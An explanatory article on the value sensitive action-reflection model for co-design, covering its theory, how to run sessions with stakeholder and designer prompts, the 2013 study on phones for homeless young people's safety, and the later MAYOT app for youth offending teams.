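# The value sensitive action-reflection model for co-design

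## The problem the model addresses and the ideas it uses

The value sensitive action-reflection model is a way of running a co-design session, in which designers and the people a technology concerns make and revise designs for it together. Participants first make a design. The organisers then introduce a prompt, such as a short story or a card, that raises a question about what matters to the people the design would affect, and the participants reconsider their design. Prompts can come from people the technology would affect (stakeholder prompts) or from designers (designer prompts). Daisy Yoo, Alina Huldtgren, Jill Palzkill Woelfer, David G. Hendry and Batya Friedman proposed the model in *A value sensitive action-reflection model*, a paper for the 2013 CHI in Paris, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

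The model grew out of value sensitive design, an approach Friedman began in the 1990s that takes account of human values throughout the design of technology. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, count Yoo and Woelfer among their former students and Huldtgren among the visiting scholars at their laboratory at the University of Washington. The five researchers were therefore working largely with their own methods, and both kinds of prompt in the 2013 paper came from the group's earlier research.

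### What goes wrong in a co-design session

Co-design depends on people who are not designers, and many of them find the work hard. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, present the model as a way to address the common difficulty of getting stakeholders to produce creative ideas or reflect on the ideas they have. Newcomers often spend too much of a session on one early idea instead of trying several. Some hesitate to propose anything because they think they know too little about the subject, and some arrive convinced that they are not creative. *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, a summary of the method for practitioners, describes the intended participants as stakeholders without experience of design principles.

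Working in a group does not solve this problem. Schoffelen, Schepers and colleagues (2013) worked on it for five years in a design research course, and report in *Making design representations as catalysts for reflective making* that groups often fail to reflect together while making something.

A session about a device can also go by without anyone mentioning values. A group designing a phone will find buttons and maps much easier to draw than dignity or trust. In *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021) reviewed 51 studies that try to bring values into software, and collected reasons why values are hard to identify. People hold them tacitly, their meaning depends on the social and cultural setting, and individuals and organisations seldom volunteer them. Koch and colleagues, in one of the reviewed studies, argue that users keep quiet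 about personal values to protect their privacy, so researchers should not ask about them directly.

A checklist of values is the obvious remedy, and researchers still use one. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts (the standing instructions behind a chatbot), showed participants thirteen values from value sensitive design, including privacy, accountability and freedom from bias. Participants picked up to five for each of three topics and explained their choices. Friedman and colleagues grant that such a list orients people quickly, but warn that any list is incomplete and that people may give the values on it more weight than equally important ones it omits. A list also yields a ranking that someone still has to turn into a design. Yoo and colleagues instead raise values when participants already have a design in front of them, as a reason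 to change it.

### Value sensitive design in brief

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", and they emphasize moral and ethical matters. Shahin and colleagues use a broader notion, listing pleasure alongside privacy and social justice.

The approach also considers the values of direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. For example, researchers who analysed a phone application for bus passengers found that the drivers were an important group of indirect stakeholders. A person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, such as an urban planner who uses a land-use simulation at work and lives in the region whose roads it helped to plan. Because indirect effects spread widely, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many affected groups as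 they can, then give priority to those strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected. A co-design session has room for only a few people, so most indirect stakeholders will be absent, but a prompt is one way to raise their concerns.

Values also conflict, and the literature calls this value tension. Friedman and colleagues compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one disturbs the others. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018), on software that analyses data about students, uses the tension between privacy and utility as its example. Tensions can arise between groups or within one person, as when a teenager wants both to be safe and to be left alone. They also shift over time. In a co-design session, a revision that meets one concern may well create another.

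Researchers in this tradition combine three kinds of investigation, conceptual, empirical and technical, and move back and forth between them. Friedman's own research on web browsers, from around 2000, supplies an example of each:

- A conceptual investigation clarifies the ideas at stake. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) gives its typical question as which values, and whose, a design process should support. In the browser research, Friedman and her co-workers analysed informed consent into five parts: disclosure and comprehension make a person informed, while voluntariness, competence and agreement make up consent.
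- An empirical investigation looks at people and the setting in which they use a technology. The researchers had participants draw what they understood by a secure connection. One drawing showed encryption of information on its way across the network, and another showed a protective box around a particular place on the web.
- A technical investigation takes the technology itself as its object. The researchers examined how browsers from 1995 to 1999 handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, and then built a plug-in for the Mozilla browser to repair some of the shortcomings they had found.

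A session using the action-reflection model partly resembles the last two, since participants show what they care about by designing something. Friedman and colleagues list the model among fourteen methods and give its purpose as "values representation and elicitation", meaning that it both presents values to people and draws out the values they hold.

### Co-design and the co-design space

Co-design comes from participatory design, an older tradition of involving future users in the design of systems. Friedman and Hendry describe participants working alongside experienced designers and contributing ideas by constructing solutions. Constructing solutions matters because people who cannot specify a requirement can often sketch or model it.

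Someone also has to design the co-design session itself. *What Do I Need to Design for Co-Design?* (2022) describes how creating two digital co-design experiences took eighteen months. It ends with three roles that designers take on in turn and four facets for them to think about, including the rhythm of engagement over space and time. The action-reflection model covers a much smaller part of that job, namely what to show participants once they have a design, and why.

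Yoo and colleagues describe the effect they want in terms of the co-design space. Design researchers use "design space" loosely to mean the room and its materials, the work in progress, or the possible designs that future users would find meaningful. Here it has the last sense, so a co-design space is the range of possible designs that participants consider during a co-design activity. Nobody can define its limits in advance. Bringing in people with different experience enlarges the space, because they think of designs that the others would have missed. They can also shrink it by recognising which designs would be useless or harmful in their own lives.

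Value sensitive design also enlarges the design space by treating rules and institutions as things to design along with the device. When researchers worked with a large software company on a shared store of code and knowledge, employees' questions and contributions could affect their reputations. The designers responded with both technical features, such as anonymous posts, and management policies on whether contributions would be rewarded in annual performance reviews.

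According to Shahin and colleagues, the prompts in the action-reflection model increase the number of design ideas and lead to divergent thinking, and the new ideas should take better account of users' values. Counting ideas is easy, but showing that they serve users' values better requires a different kind of evidence. Shahin and colleagues class the 2013 paper and 28 others of their 51 studies as "solution proposals", which they describe as papers that introduce a method and discuss its effectiveness, usually without solid validation.

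### Schön on reflection

The "action-reflection" in the model's name goes back to Donald Schön, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied how professionals think as they work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Schön described reflection-in-action, which is thinking about a task while doing it, when the thinking can still change the result. Something surprises people, they see the problem differently, and they try something else. Schön's best-known example is an architecture student, Petra, who cannot make the shape of a school building fit a sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, draws over her sketches, tries a different arrangement of classrooms, and notices as he draws that it creates useful spaces he had not planned. Schön called this a reflective conversation with the situation.

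In reflection-on-action, the designer thinks back over what they have done and asks how it led to the result. Schön wrote in *Educating the Reflective Practitioner* (1987) that this can happen afterwards, at leisure, or during a pause in the work.

Friedman and Hendry use a passage from that later book as an epigraph in their own. In the passage, Schön remarks that "designers' moves have consequences other than those intended for them". Quist could see the consequences of his moves on paper, but a phone's effects on someone who will never own it don't appear there, and even an expert can overlook them. A prompt about values can help designers notice such effects, which suggests why Schön's account needed an addition before it could serve value sensitive design.

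According to Shahin and colleagues, the 2013 paper draws on the ideas of co-design spaces and reflection-on-action. Friedman and Hendry print a diagram of the model that includes both of Schön's terms, with "reflection on action" appearing twice and "reflection in action" once. Most likely, a prompt makes participants pause their work and look back over a design they had thought finished, which is reflection-on-action. When they start to alter the design, they are reflecting in action again, with a new consideration in mind.

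### Value scenarios and Envisioning Cards

Yoo and colleagues used existing materials for both prompts, with value scenarios as the stakeholder prompt and Envisioning Cards as the designer prompt.

A value scenario is a short story of a technology in use that brings out its effects on people and their values. Designers had long written scenarios of a plainer sort, which concentrate on particular features and the immediate context of use. Friedman and colleagues list six elements that a value scenario adds or stresses:

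- implications for direct and indirect stakeholders
- key values
- widespread use
- indirect impacts
- longer-term use
- systemic effects

A single story need not give all six equal weight. One of the two scenarios that introduced the form in 2007 was about avoiding crime while finding one's way through a city. In an ordinary scenario on this subject, a visitor would check a navigation device, take the safer street and reach the hotel. A value scenario could also have the device work perfectly, but go on to a time when most pedestrians carry one, and to a shopkeeper on one of the streets they now avoid.

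Designers wrote the early value scenarios. In a 2011 study of mobile phones and the safety of homeless young people, Woelfer, Iverson and their colleagues asked the participants to write them. This suited a sensitive subject because participants could decide what to reveal and how. It also produced stories by people with first-hand knowledge that could be shown to another group, and Yoo and colleagues later reused them.

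Envisioning Cards are more general. Friedman's laboratory published the original deck of 32 in 2011. One side of each card has a title and an evocative image. The other has the title again, the card's theme, a short design activity and the criterion to which the card belongs. There are four criteria, taken from earlier research by Lisa Nathan, Friedman and others on the long-term effects of interactive systems:

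| Criterion | What it directs attention to | Example of a card |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | people whom the system affects, directly or indirectly | Non-targeted Use |
| Time | longer-term implications | Reappropriation |
| Values | positive and negative effects on what people care about | Value Tensions |
| Pervasiveness | the settings into which the system will spread | Crossing National Boundaries |

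The laboratory's page, *About VSD*, compares the cards to a pencil, which is useful for almost any job, and mentions their use in designing national health care systems in East Africa. According to Shahin and colleagues, a value scenario directs participants to the particular circumstances in which people would use the tool being designed, while a card directs them to wider social concerns that designers readily neglect. Because the cards are so general, participants must work out for themselves how a card such as Crossing National Boundaries relates to what they have just drawn.

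The second edition of the deck, *Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024), combines the original 32 cards with 13 that the laboratory published in 2018, which form a fifth suit called Multi-lifespan. This suit deals with problems that people are unlikely to solve within one lifetime, such as healing after a genocide. The two sets total 45 cards, but the new deck has 42. Its makers say that it preserves all the earlier cards, so the missing three are presumably duplicates of the "Create your Own" card, of which there is now only one. Users can use that card to add to any of the five suits or start a suit of their own. The images are unchanged, but the makers slightly reworded some cards and, on some, extended the examples of stakeholders beyond human beings to humpback whales, oceans and space.

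## How to run a session and choose the prompts

### The procedure

Friedman and colleagues describe the model as "structured, reflective, and iterative", with prompts at various points in the co-design activity. Their description and the one by Shahin and colleagues give most of the order of a session:

1. The organisers set a design problem and hand out materials.
2. The participants make a first design, such as a sketch or a rough model.
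3. The organisers introduce a prompt that raises a question of values.
4. The participants reconsider their design and revise it if needed.
5. The organisers introduce a different prompt, and the participants reconsider the revised design.
6. The participants present their designs and reflect on them.

The sixth step comes from the practitioners' summary, *Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, as does a minimum of four participants.

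According to Shahin and colleagues, the prompts encourage participants to elaborate on, evaluate and reflect on their first designs. A group elaborates when it adds a detail that the prompt suggested, and evaluates when it decides that a feature it liked would hurt somebody. If a group only adds details, the organisers could ask who might be worse off because of the design.

Friedman and Hendry print a diagram in which a stakeholder prompt and a designer prompt accompany the words "Evolving the Co-Design Space". The labels taken from Schön probably mark the pause at each prompt and the redesign work in between. The first prompt has already changed the design by the time the second is introduced, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

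Friedman and colleagues give this example of an instruction to accompany a value scenario: "revise your current design solution, if needed, to account for the scenario". The words "if needed" allow participants to leave the design alone. Without them, people who want to be helpful would probably change something at every prompt, and the organisers could not tell which changes anyone had thought necessary. Participants may also have good reasons to keep a feature, for example because the design already deals with the concern. But a tired group can treat "if needed" as permission to do nothing, so organisers can ask each group to explain what it kept as well as what it changed.

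### Choosing the prompts

Friedman and colleagues leave most of the details to whoever runs the session. They regard using any method as a skill, and expect an expert to do it differently from a novice. The advice here on those details is therefore mostly inferred from how the model works, and only the points credited to a named author come from the literature.

Stakeholders can write prompts with details that an organiser would not think to invent, such as how few minutes a bus driver has to find a toilet between trips. Their stories are most useful when the participants know little about the people a design would affect. Friedman and Hendry say that direct and indirect stakeholders can both write prompts, so a story may come from someone who will never use the product. However, collecting stories takes time and requires the writers' consent, and participants may take one person's experience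 as typical of a group. Designers can write a prompt in an afternoon and cover situations that nobody has lived through, such as a city where everyone has used an app for ten years, but they may miss what matters most to people they have never met.

Some stakeholders have reason to be careful about what they write. Friedman and colleagues mention low-level employees who have little control over a system, and advise organisers to make participation as safe as possible for them. If a driver's employer is paying for the app, sharing a story anonymously may be safer for the driver than attending the session.

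To find out whose story is missing, organisers could first use stakeholder tokens, which Friedman and Hendry added to the methods in the earlier survey. Participants list the groups that a technology affects, label a small figure for each, arrange the figures on a large sheet of paper, and draw the relations between the groups. The exercise helps identify groups that designers usually leave out.

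Organisers can choose the form of a prompt separately from who writes it. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers wrote their own value scenarios for a project on phone applications for parents of teenagers. A stakeholder could equally well write a card. A story lets participants follow how one event leads to another, which makes a harm easy to grasp, but they may simply fix the incident in the story and stop there. A card is more general, so it can lead them to a concern the organisers had not foreseen, but it can also leave them puzzled and silent for a few minutes. Turning the card's theme into a question about the product makes that silence less likely.

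Organisers should introduce a prompt once participants can explain their design, but before they become attached to it. If the prompt comes sooner, it becomes part of the design problem, and the organisers have no earlier version to compare with later ones. Keeping the first design rough also helps. Friedman and colleagues describe a project on the security of implanted heart devices in which the researchers deliberately left their mock-ups unpolished to suggest that the designs could still change.

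Shahin and colleagues describe the stakeholder prompt before the designer prompt. They also review a workshop by Lopez and colleagues in which software developers read a report of a security incident, then receive cards that help them discuss its effects. Starting with a case gives participants someone to think about before they consider society as a whole. Starting with a card may be better if the case is so upsetting that participants would think of little else afterwards.

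Friedman and colleagues do not specify a number of rounds. Two are enough to combine a story with a card, and each further round takes time and makes changes harder to trace. If a round produces no changes, the design may be ready, or the participants may need a break.

Organisers who pick the prompts can give every group the same one and compare the results. They can also choose a subject the participants have avoided. Participants who pick their own prompts may care more about the question, though they may also choose a comfortable one. As a compromise, the organisers can select four or five cards and let each group choose among them. The prompt can also come from the session itself. Barn and colleagues, whose method Shahin and colleagues also review, hold co-design workshops in which discussing a feature may reveal a concern such as a breach of privacy. They record that concern as a "value-based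 prompt" and then work on a solution.

The organisers also have to decide what to record. In their overview of design methods, Shahin and colleagues list twelve kinds of document produced by Cockton's value-centred design, but none for the action-reflection model. At a minimum, organisers should photograph the design and list its features before each prompt, then note which features the participants kept, changed, added or removed, and why. They could write the reasons in a sentence format that Harbers and colleagues devised for software requirements, which names a stakeholder, what that stakeholder needs, and the value the need supports.

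Friedman and colleagues describe coding manuals for larger sets of sessions. Researchers use these manuals to sort what participants say or draw into categories. Each category has a label, a definition and up to three sample responses. The manual for the drawings of secure web connections was ten pages long.

Even a good record cannot prove that a prompt caused a change, because people often improve a design when they look at it again. With enough participants, organisers could ask one group to revise its design without a prompt and compare the results. They could also give half the groups the card first and the other half the story first.

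### An invented example

Suppose four passengers and two designers are designing an app for reporting late buses. Their first design has five features: a button to report a late bus, a live map of delays, an alert on the passenger's phone, a public ranking of drivers by lateness, and an open comment box.

The organisers then read out a story by a driver. The driver waits while a passenger in a wheelchair boards, and reaches the next stop nine minutes late. Several people report the bus, one of them posts an insulting comment, and the driver falls to the bottom of the ranking. A week later the driver sees someone with a walking stick hurrying towards the stop, and pulls away.

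After the team revises its design, the organisers introduce a card on indirect stakeholders. The team thinks of passengers without smartphones. If the bus company sends extra buses to the routes with the most reports, areas where few people own a smartphone will lose out.

| First design | After the driver's story | After the card |
|---|---|---|
| Button to report a late bus | Kept | Kept |
| Live map of delays | Kept | Kept |
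| Alert on the passenger's phone | Kept | Changed: the alert also appears on a screen at the stop |
| Public ranking of drivers | Changed: it ranks routes | Changed: it uses the buses' location data in place of passengers' reports |
| Open comment box | Changed: passengers choose a cause from a list | Kept |
| (none) | Added: drivers can explain a delay after the trip | Kept |
| (none) | (none) | Added: a telephone number for reporting a late bus |

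After the story, the team kept three features, changed two and added one. After the card, it kept four, changed two and added one. By this count the prompts had nearly the same effect, but the first revision was mostly about blame and the second about access. The organisers would need the team's reasons to see this difference and to explain the ranking, which changed twice and was influenced by both prompts.

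Drivers were indirect stakeholders in the first design, but the revisions let them explain delays in the app, so some of them will now use it. A third prompt could be a story about a driver who spends a break typing explanations.

### When another technique serves better

The survey by Friedman and colleagues groups the model with three other methods for representing and eliciting values: value scenarios, value sketches, and mock-ups, prototypes and field trials, which it counts as one method. The model can combine several of these, since participants may sketch or build a prototype and then revise it in response to a scenario. The survey favored methods that several projects had used and refined, but for this model it cites only the 2013 paper by Yoo and colleagues. Friedman and Hendry's longer list, from two years later, cites no other study of the model either.

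Shahin and colleagues classify the model both as a method for capturing values and as a method for making designers more aware of them. They count it among seven methods that use co-design workshops to find out what people value.

A value sketch is a drawing that shows how a participant understands a technology and what matters to them about it. Sketching takes less time than a full session and does not require participants to solve a design problem. For the bus app, passengers could mark on a map the stops where they dread a long wait. Sketches work better early in a project, when the designers do not yet know what the problem is, or when participants struggle to put their views into words. The action-reflection model is more useful once there is a problem to solve and a design to revise.

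In a value-oriented interview, the interviewer asks whether a feature is all right or not all right, and why. To explore a value tension, the interviewer can describe two opposing views, with a reason for each, and ask which is closer to the interviewee's own. Interviews are better than co-design sessions for understanding individual reasons, because the interviewer can follow up an unexpected answer. They are also better for sensitive subjects, since a driver might say in private what they would not say in front of passengers. However, designers must still work out what to build after an interview, whereas participants in a co-design session try out an answer themselves. An interview can also supply material for a stakeholder prompt, if the interviewee agrees.

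Switching stakeholder roles is closer to what happens in an action-reflection session. In the project on phone applications for parents, participants first took the role of a parent whose teenager used the application, then that of a parent whose teenager had a friend whose parent used it. The second parent, an indirect stakeholder, might find that another family's phone was collecting information about their child. The exercise needs no prepared story, so it suits short sessions and projects where the team cannot reach the people concerned. However, participants have only their own idea of the other person to rely on. Passengers who play a bus driver may never think of the wheelchair ramp, which they would have learned about from the driver's story.

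Value dams and flows, by contrast, narrow the options. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to (a dam). They then emphasize the remaining options that many stakeholders like (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report a rule of thumb that strong objections from about 7–10% of stakeholders are enough to remove an option, but say the right threshold is still an open question. In the heart-device project, researchers used the method to set aside security measures that patients objected to.

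Friedman and colleagues intend designers to combine their methods, and these two fit together well because the action-reflection model can produce options and dams and flows can then reduce them. However, the threshold makes little sense within a single session. In a group of ten or fewer, each person is at least 10% of the group, so a single strong objection would remove a feature. If the bus company asked fifty drivers about the seven features and four drivers (8%) strongly objected to the ranking of routes, the designers would have grounds to drop that feature.

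## The 2013 case: mobile phones and the safety of homeless young people

Yoo and colleagues tried the model on the question of what sort of mobile phone could help homeless young people stay safe. The question and the stories they used as stakeholder prompts came from an earlier study by Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues, *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones* (2011). That study took place in Seattle's University District, a neighbourhood beside the University of Washington where nine agencies provide services for homeless young people.

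### The 2011 study

A phone can summon help, but it can also cause trouble for someone living on the street. It needs charging, for instance, and people without a home may trespass to reach a secluded power outlet. Woelfer and colleagues did not want to decide in advance what safety meant in these conditions, so they left the word undefined and gave participants several ways to express what they knew. The 43 participants came from four groups:

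| Group | Participants | Ages | Where the researchers met them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless young people | 14 men, 5 women | 19–32 | A drop-in centre, in two single-sex groups |
| Service providers | 4 women | 21–41 | Their workplace, as a group |
| University police officers | 1 man, 1 woman | both 38 | Their workplace |
| Community members | 14 men, 4 women | 18–84 | A street fair, one at a time |

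The researchers treated the young people as direct stakeholders and the other groups as indirect stakeholders, but asked everyone how a phone could keep a homeless young person safe. A few participants in the young people's group were over 30, because the researchers welcomed older participants who identified with the community.

Participants first marked up maps of the neighbourhood, then filled in a survey, wrote a story and discussed safety. They marked safe places in green and unsafe ones in red, using separate maps for day and night. The researchers analysed 50 maps, two from each participant outside the community group. They set aside the community members' maps, which did not deal with the safety of homeless young people.

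The young people largely agreed about some kinds of places. They marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe, and churches 11 times, 10 of them as safe. They marked bars eight times, always as unsafe, and six of the seven maps that included the university campus showed it as unsafe. A designer who did not know this might build a phone that directs its owner to the nearest busy, well-lit building, even if it is a bar or a lecture hall. Unsafe places made up 42% of the features on the young people's night maps and 29% on their day maps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

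The survey showed that the young people already knew about phones. Eleven of the 19 owned one, including all five women, and five more had owned one in the past.

For the story, participants wrote about how a phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. The situation could be real or made up, and they did not have to say which. The 43 stories averaged 44 words. The researchers sorted the contents under four headings: the situation, the purpose of using the phone, the technology involved, and whether the main character was looking after only themselves or other people too. A second person repeated the sorting, and the two sets of results agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement).

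### Values, function and form

Twenty-one of the 43 stories had much the same plot, in which something goes wrong and the main character phones for help. Any working phone can do that, so these stories left designers little to add, and the less common ones were more informative.

Several concerned the form of the phone. One young woman wrote that when she hitchhikes with a phone to her ear, a "weirdo" is less likely to pick her up. The driver only has to see that she could be talking to someone. A young man worried that someone who reports a crime to the police might get a beating later for snitching. The hitchhiker needs other people to notice her phone, while the witness needs to make a call without being noticed. Another young man thought that an expensive phone could make a tense situation worse, which is a reason not to make a phone conspicuous by making it look expensive.

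Among the phone functions in the stories, the researchers singled out the recording of abuse. Only three stories were about gathering evidence, and all three used the phone's ability to record. In one, a young man records police officers who harass him. In another, written by a service provider, a young woman photographs a man harassing her where she sleeps and sends the picture to service providers and the police, who arrest him. Both stories use the same feature, but a phone that automatically sent every recording to the police would be useless to the young man.

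The main findings on values concerned trust and the wish to help others. Two young men wrote stories about friends who phone to warn each other of trouble. In one, the writer's friends call to say that the police are coming, which gives him time to put his weed away. The other is a fairy tale about a big bad wolf and three little pigs, one of whom lives in a squat. Woelfer and colleagues concluded that a phone should let its owner send warnings to a group of trusted people. Because friendships on the street change quickly, the owner should also be able to add people to the group and remove them tactfully.

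Relations with the police were more mixed than these stories suggest. The young people wrote nothing positive about the police on their maps, but some said in discussion that they would call them in an emergency. They also had mixed feelings about service providers. All the young women marked the agencies as safe, but they complained about particular things the staff had done.

The participants also had practical requirements. The phone had to be cheap, survive cold, wet and repeated drops, and work at any hour. It needed a power source that did not depend on finding an outlet, a channel protected from surveillance, and a means of recovery after loss or theft.

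The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups' stories, but with four service providers and two police officers, they could have detected only very large ones. The result is therefore little evidence on whether the groups know different things. That they may is part of the reason for showing one group's stories to another, which Woelfer and colleagues planned at the end of their paper to do by using the stories as prompts for considering particular designs.

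### The co-design sessions

Yoo and colleagues carried out the plan with homeless young people, service providers and police officers, but left out the community members. According to Friedman and colleagues, participants first used paper and clay to make a prototype of a phone that might help keep a homeless young person safe. The instructions began with the same sentence as the 2011 writing task, about the special challenges homeless young people may face, and again included an assurance that there were no right answers.

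Once they had a prototype, participants received 11 of the stories from 2011. They chose one story and considered their prototype in light of the situation it described. Then, on a specification sheet, they either recorded the changes they would make or explained why the prototype needed none.

An Envisioning Card served as the designer prompt for another round of redesign. According to Friedman and colleagues, the cards helped non-designers take an active part and revise their work.

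Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Friedman and Hendry, who retell the case in their book, describe an individual prototype before and after a prompt, give the number of participants, name the cards or say whether the three groups met together. The 2011 stories still make it possible to imagine a revision. A participant might model a phone with a big red button that sounds an alarm and calls the police, then choose the story about snitching. The alarm would now look dangerous, because everyone nearby would know who made the call. The participant might replace it with a button that the owner can find by touch inside a pocket and that sends a silent message to friends. Woelfer and colleagues had suggested a panic button that the owner could use without looking.

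A card could then raise a problem with the improved version. For example, the card titled "Changing Hands" might lead the participant to wonder what happens if the owner sells the phone, or someone steals it, with the list of trusted friends still on it.

In a related project, Woelfer and Hendry gave iPods to homeless young people who had completed a course on digital technology, and later asked what had happened to the iPods. They report in Friedman and Hendry's book that whether people kept such devices often depended on more immediate needs, such as food, rent money and goodwill among friends and family. From this and the phone research, they concluded that designers of safety applications must expect homeless young people to gain and lose phones while they are still in danger.

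### How far the results support the model

Shahin and colleagues report gains in the number and variety of ideas. These gains are plausible, but the design of the sessions allows several other explanations.

None of the published accounts mentions a group that reconsidered its prototypes without a prompt, so the extra time for a second and third look at the clay may account for some of the new ideas. The specification sheet may have added a few more, since participants had to either write down a change or defend having made none, which could well have led them to think of one. The sheet also recorded changes that participants *would* make, which took less effort than rebuilding the phone and checking whether the new part fit.

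The stories raise another difficulty because their writers had answered almost the same question as the participants, and most of the stories described a use for a phone as well as a danger. A participant who reads about recording the police and adds a recorder has one more feature, but took the idea from the story. The new feature is still valuable if nobody in the room would have thought of it, but it is weaker evidence of divergent thinking. A stricter count would leave out any feature that already appeared in the chosen story.

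Comparing the two kinds of prompt is even harder because they differed in more than who made them. The stories were about homeless young people and phones, and participants picked the one they used, while the cards were general and probably came second. If the stories produced more specific features, the reason could be that they came from stakeholders, or that they were stories about the right subject and came first. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed something like a designer's story about the same kind of phone, or a card written by homeless young people.

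The best evidence in such a study is probably the reasons written on the specification sheets. If someone writes that the alarm must be silent because a bystander could take revenge, the link between the story and the change is fairly clear, however many changes were made in total. That reason would still not show that the silent alarm makes anyone safer. Testing that would require at least showing the first and revised prototypes to other homeless young people without saying which was which, and eventually building a phone that someone could carry.

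There is no sign that anyone built a working phone or application based on the prototypes. Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Friedman and Hendry mention one. Woelfer later led a group of Google volunteers who made phone applications for *Real Change*, a Seattle newspaper sold by homeless and low-income people. These applications, released in April 2015, delivered the paper digitally and handled payments, and were unrelated to the safety designs.

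Exploratory design research often ends without a product, but the people who took part may have expected one. In *Being Good at Doing Good*, Woelfer (2016) describes researchers who test a prototype and have no answer when a participant asks when it will be ready. She warns that such disappointments can damage relations with a whole community, especially one that designers have previously ignored. She advises saying at the start, preferably in writing, what the project will provide. For the *Real Change* applications, an agreement between the volunteers and the newspaper set out what the volunteers would deliver and how long they would stay.

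### Consent and control over disclosure

In the 2011 study, homeless young people volunteered through a service agency and gave their assent orally, which protected their identities. Each received a $25 gift card, in keeping with local practice, while the other participants received nothing. When the researchers met a participant on the street, they gave only a subtle greeting so that bystanders would not guess how they knew each other.

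In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, Woelfer (2015) recalls that she needed clearance from agencies for her research, and once had to give her fingerprints, but that nobody required her to ask the young people as a group for permission. She therefore had agency staff present her proposed studies to elected youth councils, whose meetings she could not attend. The councils voted on each study and approved them all. She does not say whether the phone studies were among them.

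Asking people about safety can make them feel unsafe. One young person told Woelfer and colleagues, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." Three participants marked ordinary-looking places on their maps without explaining why. The researchers suspected that something had happened there, but reasoned that pressing for details might make people stop talking altogether. Participants could also invent a story, which gave them similar protection because nobody could tell whether, for example, the man with the weed was describing his own evening.

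This protection became more important when the stories became prompts, because police officers took part in the later sessions. If the 11 stories included some by young people, as seems likely, an officer could have read one. The mixture of fact and fiction would have shielded the writer but not hidden the practice described. An officer who learns that friends phone ahead of a police visit has learned something about all of them. The researchers had met the police and the young people separately in 2011, but that offers little protection once one group can read the other's stories.

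Reusing the stories also raises a question of consent. The 2011 paper describes the plan but does not mention asking the writers about it. Woelfer later adopted Alan Borning and Michael Muller's suggestion that researchers should quote material that participants knowingly made for others to see. For her dissertation, homeless young people produced 129 drawings and stories about music, and gave explicit permission for their use in research and public exhibitions. Organisers who collect stories as stakeholder prompts could ask for similar permission, and tell the writers if police officers will read their stories.

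Woelfer and Hendry came to favour a cautious approach in which a team may decide not to build anything. In an early project, they considered digitising a paper flyer that listed service agencies' locations and opening hours. A digital version would have helped young people find the agencies, but Woelfer explains that it would also have helped pimps and abusive parents find the young people, so they left the flyer on paper. Participants in the 2013 sessions had less room to decide against building something because, although the specification sheet let them keep their design, the task required them to make a phone.

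## Later versions of the method and the ways it goes wrong

The best-documented reuse of the model also concerned phones and young people in a difficult position, but this time the researchers built the product. From 2013 to 2016, Ravinder Barn of Royal Holloway, University of London, Balbir Barn, a professor of software engineering at Middlesex University, and their colleagues developed a mobile app called MAYOT for youth offending teams. These local teams supervise young people serving community sentences in England and Wales, and each young person has a caseworker. The app was meant to remind the young people of appointments, store their contacts and give them information about their case.

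### Values against resilience

In *Resilience and Values*, Barn and Barn (2015) presented what they called a refinement of the action-reflection model that recognises a tension between values and resilience. They extended the paper as *An Exploration of Resilience and Values in the Co-design of Sociotechnical Systems* (2016). *Value-Sensitive Co-Design for Resilient Information Systems* (Primiero, Barn and Barn, 2020), written with the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero, describes the workshops most fully.

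The paper uses "resilience" in several senses. In psychology it means functioning well despite adversity, helped by things like good relationships and a safe neighbourhood. Elsewhere in the paper it means users' willingness to accept a new technology and keep using it. These senses can differ, since a young person who deletes an app because it tracks them may be coping perfectly well. Resilience can conflict with values because an app that helps someone keep to a court order may need to track their location or activities.

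The researchers held six co-design workshops, one of them a pilot, with 24 caseworkers and 14 young people from three teams in inner-city, urban and rural areas. Sixty-five professionals and young people also contributed through questionnaires. For each main feature, the researchers recorded who had proposed it, how it might support resilience, which value it put at stake, and what became of it:

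| Feature | Proposed by | Value at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message reminders to the young person and close relatives | Designers | None | Accepted |
| Photo blog or daily diary | Designers | Privacy | Likely to be accepted |
| Goals and plan for the young person | Designers | Informed consent | Accepted |
| Meter showing progress on agreed actions | Designers | Autonomy | Accepted |
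| Exclusion-zone alert | Caseworkers | Privacy | Accepted after changes |
| Curfew alert | Caseworkers | Privacy | Accepted after changes |
| Summary information about the young person | Designers | Informed consent and privacy | Rejected |

None of the seven features came from a young person. Middlesex University's *Enabling positive engagement between youth workers and young offenders through mobile apps*, an account of the project's impact for the UK's national research assessment, describes the young people as "first class designers". That seems inconsistent with the table, although they may have suggested smaller features that it omits. Their objections did change the exclusion-zone alert, but responding to other people's proposals is a smaller role than that of the 2013 participants, who made the first design themselves.

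The entry for text reminders is also odd. The researchers recorded no value for it, although texting a parent as well as the young person about a missed appointment surely puts privacy at stake.

### How a prompt changed its role

An exclusion zone is an area that a young person must stay out of. At the time, caseworkers marked these zones on printed maps and learned of a breach only after it happened. One caseworker suggested that the young person's phone could vibrate as they approached a zone.

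In the terms of the original model, this suggestion was a stakeholder prompt. The researchers turned it into a mock-up, which served as a designer prompt when they showed it to young people. The young people reacted strongly and described situations of their own, including being monitored all the time. Their reaction became a new stakeholder prompt from a different group. This is what the Barns mean by prompts changing role.

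The idea's purpose also changed: the caseworker wanted to solve a practical problem, but by the time the young people saw the idea, it had become something for them to judge. In 2013 the prompts (stories and cards) were separate from the designs (clay phones), whereas here the mock-up was both.

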